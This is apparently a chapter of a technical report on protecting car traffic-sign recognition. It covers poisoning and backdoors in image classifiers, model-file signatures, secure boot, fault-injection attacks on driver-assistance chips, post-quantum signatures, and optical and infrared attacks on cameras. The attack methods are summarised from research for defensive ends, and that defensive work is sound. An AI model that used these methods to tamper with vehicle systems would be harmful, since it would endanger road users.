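Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025) examined the third kind of poisoning in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*. They used 31,367 training pictures from the German benchmark and 3,336 from a Chinese collection with 58 kinds of sign. Their white-box attack targeted ResNet18, a common image classifier.

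A faint pattern, calculated for each kind of sign, made the network's training error as small as possible, leaving the network little to learn from the sign itself. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255. The pattern was barely visible when it could change each value by up to 4, and slightly visible when the limit was 16.

As a defence, they altered the poisoned pictures to disrupt the patterns, for example by turning them grey, changing their brightness and hue, or inverting their colours. They trained the model on the altered pictures and tested it on clean ones. If the accuracy was too low, they added another altered copy of the training data and repeated the process.

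| Largest change to a colour value | German signs: attack only | German signs: with defence | Chinese signs: attack only | Chinese signs: with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.90% | – | 98.56% | – |
| 4 | 52.10% | 99.86% | 70.26% | 98.32% |
| 8 | 22.38% | 99.59% | 45.44% | 98.32% |
| 16 | 10.6% | 96.05% | 25.18% | 98.08% |

The defence did better than adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images. Against the strongest attack on the German signs, adversarial training restored accuracy to only 91.52%.

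The researchers also built a detector, a small network that sorts pictures into clean and poisoned ones. It correctly sorted more than 99% of the German pictures at all three strengths. But it was trained on examples of the same attack, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would recognise an unfamiliar one.

Leaving just 5% of the training pictures clean largely defeated the attack, raising the model's accuracy from about 10% to more than 90%. An attacker would therefore need to control nearly the whole collection, which is most plausible if a carmaker buys all its pictures from one supplier.

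This also makes the defence less useful than the table suggests. The defence needs clean pictures to check whether the accuracy is high enough, and a team that has them could add some to the training data instead. For the German signs, 5% is about 1,570 pictures, and the researchers had 7,842 clean pictures for testing.

If the test pictures come from the same poisoned collection as the training pictures, they may contain the same faint patterns, and the model could still score highly. The carmaker should therefore obtain its test data separately and keep it under separate control.

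The study did not test the defence against backdoors. The defence would probably do little against a backdoor triggered by a yellow note, because the note is still visible as a light patch in a greyscale image.

### Backdoors on real signs

Triggers also work on physical signs, though the results depend heavily on what the attacker controls. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used fluorescent ink that is invisible until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on the sign, so a road crew inspecting it by day would see nothing wrong.

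In 104 photographs of real signs, taken from 5 metres away, the trigger succeeded at least 94% of the time. It could hide a sign, change its reading or make a blank board look like a sign to the model. The detectors' accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 0.14 percentage points on average. The trigger succeeded far less often when the camera was more than 20 metres away.

Yuan and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the whole model and publishes it for others to download. An attacker who can only add pictures may have a harder time, as Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+*. They used a blue square to make signs disappear from the results of four detectors.

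When the attacker could change only the training data, the square hid between less than 1% and about 72% of the real signs, depending on the detector and the attack. When Dunnett and colleagues also changed the training program to penalise the network for naming the true sign whenever the square was present, the square hid about 60% to 85% of the signs.

Data poisoning was better at making detectors report a wrong sign, but two of the four detectors usually reported the true sign as well. The car would then have two readings for one sign, and the effect would depend on how it chooses between them.

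A trigger can look like an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone or a patch of mud, instead of a sticker. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to blend such triggers into road scenes. The average success rate was about 11% higher than with earlier methods. The attack concerned lane markings, but people who check training pictures of traffic signs face the same problem.

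### Origin records, hashes and signatures

For each batch of pictures, the carmaker should record who took them, when and where, who labelled them, and which models were trained on them. If someone later finds a poisoned picture, engineers can use this record to trace the other pictures from the same source and the cars that use models trained on them. The record does not stop any of the three kinds of poisoning. It is only as reliable as the people who fill it in, and even an honest supplier may not know that its pictures are poisoned.

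A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. The carmaker can list the hash, label and origin of every picture and put a digital signature on the list. The training program then recalculates the hashes and does not begin training if anything differs.

A signed list stops all three kinds of poisoning if the attacker makes the change after the list is signed. It does not reveal data that was already bad before signing, or changes the training program makes to a picture after loading it. Malicious code could add a trigger at that point, so engineers have to review and sign the training code too.

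Hashes only help if someone checks them. Gu and colleagues found a model in a popular public repository whose file did not match its published hash. None of the model's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 entries had no hash. The researchers suspected a forgotten update rather than an attack, but the example shows why a program should check hashes automatically.

Separation of duties means that nobody can both change the data and approve the change. For example, the clerk who enters a label cannot sign the dataset list, and the engineer who trains the model cannot write to the picture store. This makes every kind of poisoning harder for one insider, but it does not stop two insiders who work together, an intruder who has taken over both accounts, or a supplier who delivers poisoned pictures.

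### Checking the labels

For signs where an error could be dangerous, such as speed limits and stop signs, two people can label each picture without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a third person decides. If each of the first two mislabels 1% of the pictures and their mistakes are independent, both will mislabel about one picture in 10,000.

Double labelling catches most wrong labels. It also catches backdoors that depend on them, such as a picture of a stop sign with a yellow note on it that has been labelled "80". But it can fail if both clerks accept the same suggestion from a labelling program, and it misses faint perturbations and backdoors that use correctly labelled images.

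Attackers may need to poison very few pictures. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning 0.01% of the training data, which is five pictures in one collection of 50,000 general images. Most of the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time, even when the poisoned pictures had correct labels. The researchers did not test road signs.

Random spot checks take less work than labelling everything twice, but they often miss rare changes. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a check of 500 pictures has a better than 99% chance of including at least one wrong label. If only five of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, the same check has about a 5% chance of including one, and the reviewer still has to notice the trigger.

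### Checking purchased data and pretrained models

A carmaker can check purchased pictures by training a small model on its own pictures and inspecting the purchased ones where the model's output differs from the label. This finds many wrong labels, including those on pictures with a trigger, but it can miss a backdoor whose pictures are labeled correctly. Adding pictures from the carmaker's own cars to the training data weakens the perturbation attack but does little against a backdoor that needs only a few pictures.

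Pictures from an image generator need the same checks, even if the carmaker runs the generator itself. Aiken and colleagues showed that the poison can come from the downloaded program.

Many companies save time by starting from a pretrained model, which has already learned to recognise general shapes, and adapting it to their own signs. This retraining may not remove a backdoor in the original model. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored model for US signs on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained model correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs, slightly more than a normal model's 72.7%, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

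The carmaker should get pretrained models from a known source, check their signatures and ask for records of their training data. A signature protects against someone replacing the model in transit, but not against a publisher who planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Tests on clean pictures can expose damage from wrong labels or perturbations, but finding a backdoor requires searching for its trigger.

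### Searching for triggers

The simplest search is to put likely triggers, such as notes, tape and coloured squares, on test pictures and see whether the model's answers change. This takes little effort but only finds triggers that engineers think of.

A program can also work backwards from the model to look for a trigger, a pattern that activates hidden behaviour. Aiken and colleagues tried this on their backdoored image generators. For the German signs, the program found a working trigger in at least 13 of 15 attempts at every setting. But it searches one sign at a time and produces 512 pictures per attempt for a person to inspect, or about 110,000 pictures for five attempts at each of the 43 signs. Many of the triggers it found also had only a weak effect.

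Another approach looks for suspicious pictures during training. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, use the fact that networks usually learn pictures with a trigger unusually quickly. They measure how uncertain the network is about each picture by its entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is the probability the network gives to one of the possible signs. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11, while 50%, 30% and 20% give 1.03. The method adjusts each picture's entropy to a common scale and adds it up over many rounds of training. It then trains a new model on only the pictures with high totals.

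This method removed every backdoor the researchers tested, with little loss of accuracy, but it assumes that the attacker cannot interfere with the training itself. It would probably miss pictures that are simply mislabeled, because they are hard for the network to learn and the method keeps hard pictures.

### Retraining from a known good version

Some extra training on clean pictures, known as fine-tuning, is often not enough to repair a model with a backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean street pictures, and in most cases the trigger still hid more than 40% of the signs.

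*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports a similar problem with the German signs. The attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data, and 71% to 90% of attempts with the trigger still succeeded after fine-tuning, depending on which of three methods the defender used.

It is safer to discard the model, remove the suspicious batch and train a new model on the last dataset version that engineers have reason to trust, using a trusted starting model and trusted training code. This removes all three kinds of poisoning if the attack happened after that version was created, but it doesn't remove anything planted earlier. An old signature alone is therefore weak evidence that a version is clean.

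To make this possible, the carmaker has to keep old pictures, labels, code and starting models, along with their signed lists. Speed limit detection must stay reliable for 14 years after a car is made, so the carmaker may need these files long after the engineers who built the first model have left.

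## Protecting the model file and the computer that runs it

Clean training data is of little use if someone tampers with the finished model. Anyone who can alter the model's parameters (weights) can make the car read the village's 30 km/h sign as 80 in every frame, so tracking the sign will not reveal the error. The model file therefore needs integrity protection.

Sometimes the model file also needs to be kept secret, because someone with a copy can prepare a white-box attack on a desktop computer, trying thousands of patterns without driving past a sign.

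### What a hash and a signature prove

Comparing the model file's hash with a stored hash shows whether the file has changed since the stored hash was computed, but not who made the file. If the stored hash is kept next to the model in ordinary storage, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace both.

A digital signature lets the car check its model file using a pair of keys. The carmaker calculates the file's hash and signs it with a private key. The car holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key approved exactly this file. The public key doesn't have to be secret, but an attacker must not be able to replace it.

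| What happened to the model file | Hash stored beside the file | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|
| A storage fault changed one value | Detects it | Detects it |
| An attacker replaced the file and its hash | Misses it | Detects it |
| An attacker put back an older model that the carmaker had signed | Misses it | Misses it, unless the car also checks the version number |
| The model learned from poisoned pictures before the carmaker signed it | Misses it | Misses it |
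| An attacker stole the private key and signed a false model | Misses it | Misses it |

Anyone who stole the private key could sign a false model, and every car that trusts the key would accept it. The carmaker should therefore keep the key out of the cars and off engineers' laptops, and require two people to approve each signature.

### From the key in hardware to the model file

A signature check gives no protection if an attacker can replace the program that performs it. Secure boot addresses this by checking each piece of software before the computer runs it, with the first check performed by code that nobody can change.

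Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, reconstructed this procedure in the computer behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The chip starts a small program in its read-only memory. The chip also contains the hash of Tesla's root certificate, a file with the public key at the top of the chain.
2. The program reads the root certificate from ordinary storage, calculates its hash and compares it with the one in the chip.
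3. The root key confirms a second certificate, which confirms the key that Tesla uses to sign software.
4. With that key, the program checks the first boot loader, a program whose job is to start other programs.
5. Each program then checks the next one before starting it, up to the operating system.

The recognition program has to extend the secure boot chain by checking the signature on the model package before it loads the weights. Engineers can easily forget this step because secure boot deals with programs and a model file is data. If they do, an intruder could change how the car recognizes signs by altering only the model file.

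### When a check fails

The car's control unit can keep a second signed copy of the software and model, and could return to it if a new version fails its check. The boot loader in wolfSSL's *wolfBoot Port for NXP T2080 QorIQ for Avionics*, a product for aircraft computers, returns to the previous version in that case.

If both copies fail, the car should switch off sign recognition, clear the speed limit from the display and light the warning that EU rules require for such failures. The car should still start, since the driver can read signs without help. If a wrong model could stop the car from starting, an attacker could strand thousands of cars by damaging one file.

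Switching the function off creates a smaller problem, because an owner who is tired of the beeping could damage the file on purpose. A warning light that stays on until a workshop repairs the file makes this less attractive, and a log entry helps the workshop see what happened.

### Files that are easily forgotten

An attacker may not need to touch the weights at all. Several small files determine how the car uses the network's output:

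| File | What it does | What a change could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Class list | Links each output of the network to a sign | Swapping two entries turns every 30 into an 80 |
| Thresholds | Set how certain and how consistent the readings must be | The car ignores real signs or accepts a single bad reading |
| Country settings | Set the units and the local sign rules | The car takes 30 km/h to mean 30 mph, or about 48 km/h |
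| Camera calibration | Records the camera's exact position and angle | The car assigns an exit-lane sign to the main road |
| Image settings | Prepare the picture for the network | Swapped colour channels turn the red border blue |

UNECE includes falsified configuration parameters among the threats in Annex 5 of UN Regulation 155, although its examples are brake data and airbag thresholds.

The carmaker can put the class list, thresholds and image settings in the same package as the model. It should sign the package as a whole, so that nobody can combine a genuine model with a genuine class list from another version.

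The carmaker cannot sign the camera's calibration in advance, because it differs from car to car and changes when a workshop replaces the windscreen. The car can protect it with a message authentication code, a check value that requires a secret key to create or verify. After an authorised workshop has calibrated the camera, the control unit calculates the code with its own key and verifies it at every start.

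### Where the keys are kept

Keys need better protection than ordinary files. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) describes the hardware security module, a protected part of a car chip that stores keys and performs cryptographic work. The main software can use the module to check a signature or decrypt a file, but it cannot read the key.

In the strongest designs, the module has its own processor and memory and stays trustworthy even if an attacker controls the main processor. Cheaper designs run the security software on the main processor, where a configuration error is more likely to expose the keys.

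The number of cars that share a key also matters. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* analyses a representative gateway, the control unit that connects a car's networks. Its message keys differ from car to car and never leave the security module. But the secret that unlocks privileged diagnostic access is stored in the gateway's software and is the same in every car of that type, so someone who extracts it from one car could use it on all the others.

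### Diagnostic access and separation

Workshops use diagnostic access to reprogram control units, so weak access control there can undo much of the protection elsewhere. Each car should have its own diagnostic credentials, and each user should have only the rights the job requires. A windscreen workshop, for example, needs to write a new camera calibration but not a new model. Even someone with full diagnostic rights should be unable to install a model without a valid signature.

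The entertainment system runs apps and connects to phones and the internet, which gives intruders many ways in. Sign recognition is therefore safest on a separate computer. If the two share a chip, designers can divide it with a hypervisor, a program that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. The recognition program only needs to read the model file, so designers can reserve write access for the update program.

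Separating the entertainment computer from the Autopilot computer helped to some extent in Tesla's cars. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the description of a talk at a German hacker congress, mentions an earlier attack in which the speakers changed files on the entertainment computer and temporarily activated paid features. They attacked the Autopilot computer separately.

### The cost in start-up time

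According to *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026), control units have to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, and checking a complete software image for tampering generally takes longer. For example, a security module that hashes 200 megabytes per second would need 250 milliseconds to check a 50-megabyte model.

The same paper describes several ways around this. A control unit can start working while its security module checks the software in the background, beginning with the most important blocks. It can also check the software when the car shuts down, but an attacker who opens the unit overnight could change the file after the check. Alternatively, one control unit can check the others when the car starts.

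Background checking suits sign recognition well because the car can withhold the speed limit until the check finishes, and a driver still leaving a parking space will hardly notice the delay.

Decryption adds to start-up time. *SmmPack* (2024) measured the delay on a PC-class board with a 2.0 GHz processor, where decrypting 39 small software modules added about 0.36 seconds, or 2.77% of the start-up time. Fetching the key took 0.23 seconds, and decrypting roughly 780 kilobytes took the other 0.13. At the same speed, a 50-megabyte model would take more than 8 seconds, so a car with encrypted weights needs hardware that decrypts much faster.

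### Faults in the weights and checks while the model runs

Secure boot checks the model file in storage, but the network runs from a copy in working memory. Secure boot will not detect changes to that copy after start-up.

Changing a single bit can alter a weight slightly or enormously, depending on which bit it is. Suppose a weight has the value 5 and the computer stores it in 8 bits as 00000101. If the last bit flips, the weight becomes 4, and the network will probably read signs as before. If the first bit flips, the weight becomes −123. In the common 32-bit format for decimal numbers, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can outweigh every other value in the calculation.

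Radiation or ageing memory can flip bits by accident. An attacker can also cause faults by disturbing a chip's power supply or clock, or by aiming electromagnetic pulses or a laser at it. *DeepLaser* (2018) describes lasers as the most precise of the common techniques, able to flip single bits. A 2025 survey of fault attacks, also titled *SoK*, lists published work in which flipped bits or skipped instructions made neural networks misclassify their input.

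Faults during training can do lasting damage. *DeepBaR* (2024) planted backdoors in common image classifiers, including ResNet-50, by causing faults during fine-tuning. That attack threatens the carmaker's training computers more than the finished car. To change weights in a moving car with a laser or an electrical fault, an attacker would have to install equipment next to the chip, and someone with that much access could tamper with the camera cable instead. Accidental faults and intruders who can write to memory are probably more pressing for most carmakers.

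Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits. The control unit can recalculate the hash of the weights in memory at regular intervals and reload the file if the hash has changed. It can also run the network on a stored picture of a 30 speed limit sign and compare the scores with the expected ones. This test finds broad damage and some errors in the processor, but it would miss a backdoor.

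An attacker who fully controls a control unit can falsify the checks it runs on itself, so it helps to have another unit check it. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* describes an earlier design in which any control unit can challenge any other. The challenged unit uses trusted hardware to calculate a signature over its software, and the challenger compares it with a stored signature.

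### What researchers have extracted from car computers

Researchers have repeatedly defeated secure boot on driver-assistance hardware by causing faults in the chip. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, studied the Nvidia Tegra X2, which Tesla used in an earlier Autopilot computer and Mercedes-Benz in its entertainment system. With physical access to a developer kit and cheap, readily available equipment, they ran their own code with the highest privileges and extracted the chip's built-in start-up program and keys for decrypting later software.

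Nvidia confirmed that faults affected the chip and said that all its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. A software update cannot easily prevent the attack on the older ones.

Tesla later switched to chips of its own design, but these were also vulnerable. An attack presented in a 2023 CCC talk gained full control of an Autopilot computer and could extract any code and user data. It also obtained the computer's unique key, which identifies it to Tesla's servers.

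Kühnapfel and colleagues examined the two generations that Tesla introduced in 2019 and 2023, again with physical access to the circuit board. They found no new protection against their attack in the 2023 generation. On the single chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 206. At 33 attempts per second, that is roughly one success every six seconds. A chip that imposed a longer delay after each failed start would slow such an attack considerably.

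Tesla also encrypts the weights. The neural processor decrypts them in its own secure memory, and they never leave that memory in readable form. But the researchers could extract the decryption key. The chip's root key and another built-in key appeared to be safe. They advise keeping keys in hardware slots where the encryption engine can use them but software cannot read them.

Encryption also fails to protect the weights if an attacker can work them out from the network's behaviour. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) showed that faults during a calculation can reveal a network's parameters. In experiments with a common software library, the recovered values differed from the real ones by less than 10⁻¹³. The method applies to networks whose early layers are known, which is common when companies adapt a public pretrained model.

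These results affect the risk rating for a replaced model file, which scored 21 points in the illustrative assessment above. If secure boot forces the attacker to use specialised equipment, ISO/SAE 21434 adds 4 points, raising the total to 25 and lowering the attack feasibility rating from low to very low. But an assessor should hesitate to add those points for a chip that researchers have already defeated with cheap equipment.

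Tampering with someone else's car would still be much harder than attacking one's own board. Bittner and colleagues note that their approach does not permanently change what the chip accepts. The attacker would therefore have to leave a device inside the car that repeats the fault at each start.

### Whether secrecy is worth the cost

The main security reason to keep the model secret is that even partial knowledge of it helps an attacker. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) found that attacks succeeded significantly more often when the attacker had reconstructed how the network's layers were arranged. Carmakers also want to keep the model from competitors.

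An attacker can do without the model file. Public collections contain tens of thousands of labelled sign pictures, enough to train a substitute model and develop a patch against it. That patch may also fool the real car, although results vary widely. The attacker can also buy the same car and test patches on it.

Secrecy is also fragile. Even if each car encrypts the weights with a different key, the decrypted weights are the same, so one successful extraction exposes the model in every car. The carmaker cannot make those weights secret again and can only train a new model.

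Encryption can also keep out people with good reasons to examine the system. According to the CCC talk description, Tesla's protection makes it harder for outsiders to read camera recordings that could help explain a crash. Kühnapfel and colleagues add that independent access lets researchers look for privacy violations and security flaws.

Integrity protection should come first, because a changed file is dangerous whether or not the original was secret. Encrypting the weights is a reasonable extra if the chip can do it quickly, since it removes the easiest way to copy the model. But engineers should still test sign recognition as if the attacker had the file. The carmaker should also give crash investigators a way to read the data they need.

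### Signatures that can be replaced

Medam and Bruce put the working life of vehicles at 10 to 20 years, so a car built in 2027 may need to detect speed limits reliably until 2041. The start-up program and root keys often cannot be changed after manufacture. If someone learned to forge signatures under the algorithm built into the chip, a false model could pass every check in the chain.

In *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on Vehicle Network Processors*, Bos, Carlson and colleagues (2022) explain that a large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the usual basis for digital signatures. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to withstand such a computer.

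New mathematics can also weaken an algorithm. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and described no immediate threat to the public, so the statement does not show that vehicle signatures are broken. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

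Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the same move. Its advice does not bind carmakers, but much of it is relevant to cars. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that software signatures and hardware roots of trust may be hard to update during a device's life. Buyers who ignore this warning may later have to replace the hardware.

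iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA requires ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of a NIST standard, for signatures. The agency also wants operators to isolate systems they cannot upgrade. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* adds that systems should have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. That is negligible beside a model file but can be a lot for a small security module.

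The new algorithms may also have weaknesses. In November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by an independent group of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are already far from practical. It recommends continuing the transition, using the highest security level each application can support, and making every algorithm replaceable.

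Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an attack found with AI significantly weakened HAWK, another proposed post-quantum signature scheme, which no production system depended on.

CIRG also encourages combining algorithms based on different mathematics. The wolfSSL boot loader can require both an elliptic-curve signature and an ML-DSA signature, so a forger would have to break both. A carmaker could instead pair ML-DSA with the hash-based SLH-DSA. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that the November attack does not affect SLH-DSA.

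Car chips can already run some of these checks. Bos and colleagues built a low-memory version of Dilithium, the algorithm that became ML-DSA, into the secure boot of an NXP car processor and designed it to resist fault attacks. According to Industry EMEA's *NXP advances post quantum security across product portfolio*, NXP plans to support post-quantum algorithms on its new S32N and S32K5 car chips and to release software updates for existing products capable of running them.

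Such an update can give an older car a new signature check for its model file, because ordinary software performs that check, but it cannot change the program in the chip's read-only memory. If the old algorithm were broken, an attacker who could write to the car's storage could forge the first boot loader and bypass the newer checks that run after it. These cars would have to rely more on locked diagnostics and separation from the entertainment system.

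In new cars, designers can store the hashes of two root keys in the chip, each key for a different algorithm, and include a switch that permanently disables either key. UN Regulation 155 gives them a reason to do this, since Annex 5 lists the use of algorithms that are "already or soon to be deprecated" as a threat.

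## Protecting the camera, its cable and the vehicle network

A genuine model on a well-protected computer will still misread the village's 30 km/h sign if the picture it receives is wrong. An attacker can disturb the picture while the camera is forming it, or replace it on the cable to the control unit. Even if the model reads the sign correctly, the attacker can forge the message that carries the speed limit to the speed assistance system.

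### How an automotive camera forms an image

The lens focuses light onto a sensor with a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell measures only how much light arrives, so it sits behind a tiny red, green or blue filter that allows the camera to record colour. These filters also let through some near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so most cameras have another filter to block it. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) explain in *Invisible Reflections* that some production cars omit this filter so the camera sees better at night.

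Many sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the rows of the picture one after another. Neighbouring rows therefore record slightly different moments, as *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) explains. For example, a sensor that takes 27 milliseconds to read 1,080 rows would read a sign 50 metres away, which fills 40 rows, in one millisecond. A global shutter exposes all rows at once.

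According to *ISETHDR* (2024), headlamps and street lamps at night can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas next to them, a range too wide for most sensors to capture in one exposure. Many cameras therefore take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range imaging. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones in dark areas. One sensor design uses exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. The merging software assumes that the lighting stays the same across all the exposures.

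### Infrared light on the sign

Sato and colleagues pointed an infrared laser at real aluminium stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. People could not see the reflection, but cameras without an infrared filter recorded a coloured spot, often purple or magenta. Indoors, with the laser and the camera 3 metres from the sign, the attack always succeeded on all four cameras tested, two of which were designed for cars. The laser also worked at distances of up to 25 metres. Outdoors, with the camera in a vehicle moving at up to 13 km/h, the success rate was at least 80.5%.

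The study counted any wrong or missing reading as a successful attack. That is enough to hide a sign, but making a car adopt a limit of 80 km/h would require the same wrong reading from frame to frame. The researchers also used their own cameras and recognition models, not a carmaker's built-in system, and assumed that the attacker could observe the model's results. A car covers the last 20 metres before the sign in 5.5 seconds at the test speed of 13 km/h, but in 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h, so the results may not hold in normal traffic.

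*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an infrared attack that does not need a laser and tests it from camera positions in different driving lanes. The success rate fell when the camera viewed the sign from a steeper angle.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack using an infrared persistence-of-vision display, in which fast-moving lights appear to form a picture. The attacker can change the picture or switch it on remotely, so the sign could look normal to every car except the chosen one. The paper reports high success rates in tests with two kinds of sign and 12 recognition models, at distances of up to 20 metres.

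### Flickering light and row-by-row readout

A rolling shutter reads an image row by row, so a lamp that flickers fast enough is bright for some rows and dark for others. The camera records stripes even though a person sees steady light. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an attack that uses an LED near a traffic sign to put coloured stripes across the sign in the camera's image.

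The attack has to cause the same wrong reading in enough consecutive frames, but the stripes drift up or down if the flicker does not match the camera's timing. To control the stripes carefully, the attacker needs information about the camera and a running estimate of the sign's position and size in the picture. This is difficult when the car is moving. In the example above, the sensor reads the whole sign in one millisecond at 50 metres and in a quarter of a millisecond at 200 metres, where the sign covers only 10 rows.

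Ordinary LEDs can cause a similar problem without any attacker. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance cameras and chips, explains that a camera's short daytime exposure can fall in a moment when an LED traffic light is off. Many electronic speed limit signs also use LEDs, so carmakers have a reason to deal with flicker even if they consider the attack unlikely.

### Light aimed at the camera

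Attackers can also shine light directly into the lens. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) used lens flare (reflections inside the lens) and the camera's automatic exposure to create false objects in the image or alter real ones.

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the way a camera merges long and short exposures. A pulsed lamp may add a lot of light to the long exposure and very little to a short one. The software then merges inconsistent pictures, and the result can be too dark or too bright.

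The researchers first tested seven ordinary cameras indoors, in dim light, with the lamp 2 metres away. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro, and about a third from a home security camera, were at least 80% darker than under steady light of the same strength. Other cameras produced brighter pictures or lost contrast in places. One camera took only single exposures, yet 27% of its frames lost at least half their brightness, so merging exposures cannot explain all of the darkening.

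The researchers then tested a comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance computer with its own cameras, in a parked car. The lamp stood 3 metres directly in front of the camera. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, but a speed limit sign became brighter in every frame. The sign's measured contrast with the background rose by at least 44%, although the pictures showed glare around it. These measurements do not show whether software would have misread the sign, and the researchers did not test a carmaker's built-in camera.

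In simulations, the attack's effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds. In daylight, brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest settings. The evidence that this attack can disrupt sign recognition is therefore much weaker than the evidence for shining infrared light on the sign. The attack is most plausible at night against a stationary or slow-moving car.

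### Film, extra lenses and scratches

Someone with access to a parked car can put material over the camera lens or on the windscreen in front of it. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues tested a transparent film that bends light by a fixed angle, both in the laboratory and on a research vehicle. Shifting the view by 20° significantly disturbed lane detection and could send the vehicle into the opposite lane, according to their abstract in the programme of a vehicle security conference (USENIX, *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026).

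The film had little effect on how confidently the software detected objects, so the car could probably still read the 30 sign, but it would see the sign in the wrong place. If the camera covers 60° and its pictures are 1,920 pixels wide, a 20° shift moves an object at the centre of the picture by about 600 pixels. The car could then apply a sign on an exit lane to the main road.

*Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) examined an attack that places a small extra lens about 5 centimetres in front of the camera. The lens makes objects look larger or smaller, so software that judges distance from a single camera gets the distance wrong. A car that misjudges the distance to a sign could apply a speed limit too early or too late.

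The damage can also stay hidden most of the time. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied small scratches on the lens or its cover that produce streaks only when a bright light passes. A workshop that checks the camera's pictures in ordinary light might find nothing wrong. The study also concerns distance estimation, but a streak across a sign could plausibly hide a digit.

### Sound and electromagnetic fields

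Some cameras steady the picture using a motion sensor. Sound at the sensor's natural frequency can make it register movement that is not happening, and the camera blurs the picture by correcting for it. Researchers have demonstrated this with a smartphone camera. Windscreen cameras usually have a fixed lens, and the attack does not apply to the many that have no stabilisation.

A strong electromagnetic field can induce voltages in the camera's electronics or cable and change the image data. In laboratory experiments, researchers have used this method from close range to add coloured stripes to images and make parts of them disappear. A car's metal body and cable shielding make this harder. UN Regulation No. 10 also requires tests of vehicles' immunity to radio interference, but those tests do not cover an attacker who tunes a signal to a particular camera. There is little public evidence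 on how well such interference works against sign recognition in a production car.

### Matching the defence to the cause

| Cause | Suitable defence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared light | A filter that blocks it | The camera sees less at night |
| Flicker during row-by-row readout | A global shutter, or an exposure longer than the flicker cycle | Long exposures blur moving objects |
| Pulses during merged exposures | Discarding an exposure that contradicts the others | Harmless changes in lighting can look similar |
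| Film, extra lens or scratch | Comparing the view with the stored calibration and looking for blur or streaks | Dirt and repairs can cause the same signs |
| Sound | Damping, or a camera without motion-based stabilisation | More material, or more blur on rough roads |
| Electromagnetic field | Shielding, plus error checks on the image data | Error checks cannot restore a lost picture |

Kühr and colleagues recommend an infrared filter, the simplest of these measures. It does not stop attacks that use visible light. A carmaker that wants infrared vision at night could add a second camera with a filter and compare the two images. An infrared spot would appear only in the unfiltered one.

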